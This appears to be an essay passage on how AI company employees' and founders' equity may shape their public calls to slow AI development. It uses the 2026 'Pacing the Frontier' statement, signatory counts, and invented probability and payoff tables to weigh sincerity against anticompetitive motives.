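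A company's threat to take away former employees' equity can silence them even if the company never carries it out. Suppose 100 people leave a developer, and 40 of them think it is careless about safety. If 30 of those 40 keep quiet to protect their equity and everyone else speaks freely, the public hears from 70 people, of whom only 10 (14%) are critical. Unpublished trials distort the medical evidence in a similar way.

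The remedies differ too. A company can end this kind of silence by cancelling the agreements. An employee who has sold all her shares has none left to lose by speaking out, although she could still be sued. Jha and Shayo's participants, by contrast, kept their new political views after they no longer had their shares.

### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" own

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. More people signed over the following days.

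akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a record of the signatories on the first day, gives their employers and many of their job titles. It doesn't say what anyone owns.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Most of the signatories probably hold equity in their employers, but their stakes must vary enormously. The list includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of the company's other co-founders, but also a recruiter and several salespeople. About three-quarters of the signatories work for Anthropic or OpenAI, whose value depends almost entirely on AI. Google and Meta also earn a great deal from advertising, so an employee there with shares worth the same amount may stand to gain or lose less from AI policy.

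The list can't show whether owning more shares makes people more or less likely to sign. Finding out would require comparing signatories with colleagues in similar jobs who didn't sign, and knowing what both groups owned. Even that comparison would be limited, because 267 of the signatories were anonymous.

In September, Amodei made a more specific appeal in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

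### Speech against interest

People tend to believe a statement more readily if it goes against the speaker's interests. When the owners of AI companies say that AI development may need to slow down, they seem to be arguing against their own wealth, so people may conclude that they are sincere.

How much we learn from an executive's call for a slowdown depends on how often people would call for one without believing it is necessary. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an executive privately believes a slowdown is necessary, and then he calls for one. The percentages below are invented.

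| Effect of a slowdown on his wealth | Chance he calls for it if he believes it | Chance he calls for it if he doesn't | Probability he believes it, after the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| He loses money | 20% | 2% | 91% |
| He gains money | 60% | 30% | 67% |

The first call is much stronger evidence of sincerity, because few people would give up money for something they didn't believe. But even 91% is only the probability that he believes what he says. He can still be wrong, and he may have reached his view by talking mainly to colleagues who share it.

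One reading of the 2026 calls is that a slowdown would cost the signatories money, because it would delay new models and the value of an AI company depends heavily on future growth. An employee who owns $2 million of shares would lose $400,000 if a slowdown reduced their value by 20%.

Signing the letter costs her far less. If her name makes a slowdown one ten-thousandth more likely, her expected loss is only $40. A founder with a $1 billion stake, whose support makes a slowdown one percentage point more likely, would expect to lose $2 million. Both asked only for tools that governments might use later, which probably costs less than asking for a slowdown now. OpenAI's employees also didn't have to defy their employer. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic had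 already raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

The other reading is that a slowdown would protect the companies from competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the pressure to neglect safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by defecting. The invented figures below show what one developer might be worth, in billions of dollars, depending on what it and its only rival do.

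| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Developer races | 100 | 130 |
| Developer slows down | 60 | 110 |

This developer loses $40 billion if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. But it gains $10 billion if a government makes both slow down, perhaps because it can spend less on computing power. Its shareholders could therefore support a binding rule for purely selfish reasons. Complying with a rule might also cost so much that new companies can't enter the market.

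Anthropic's position on other policies gives some support to the view that safety advocacy protects companies from competitors. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that Anthropic was absent from an industry letter in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. The company had also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model on another model's answers. Both open models and distillation help competitors, so Anthropic's shareholders might benefit from restrictions on them. But Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models, and it gave the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks as reasons for its concern. The Next Web also reported that the companies whose staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" had championed openness days earlier, which would be surprising if they wanted to keep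 competitors out.

Giving up equity is a clearer sacrifice. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused OpenAI's terms. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Their choices are good evidence that they believed what they said, but not much evidence about the colleagues who stayed and kept their shares.

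Share prices could help tell the two readings apart. If a binding slowdown would cost the leading developers money, their shares should fall when one becomes more likely. If it would protect them, their shares should rise and those of smaller competitors should fall. The best test would be a political surprise, such as an unexpected result in a close vote on a bill. An AI accident that made a slowdown more likely would be a poor test, because the accident itself would also affect prices. Shares in Google's parent company and Meta trade every day, but these companies' other businesses would obscure the effect. A company that rarely sells shares may have no share price from the time of the surprise.

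Knowing exactly which rules each company supports would also help. A limit on only the largest training runs would mostly restrict the leading developers, so a leader that lobbied for one would probably be acting against its financial interest, especially if some rivals were exempt. A licence with a high fixed cost would hurt small companies more. If a leading developer supported the licence but opposed the limit, its calls for a slower pace would be much weaker evidence of what its owners believe about the danger.
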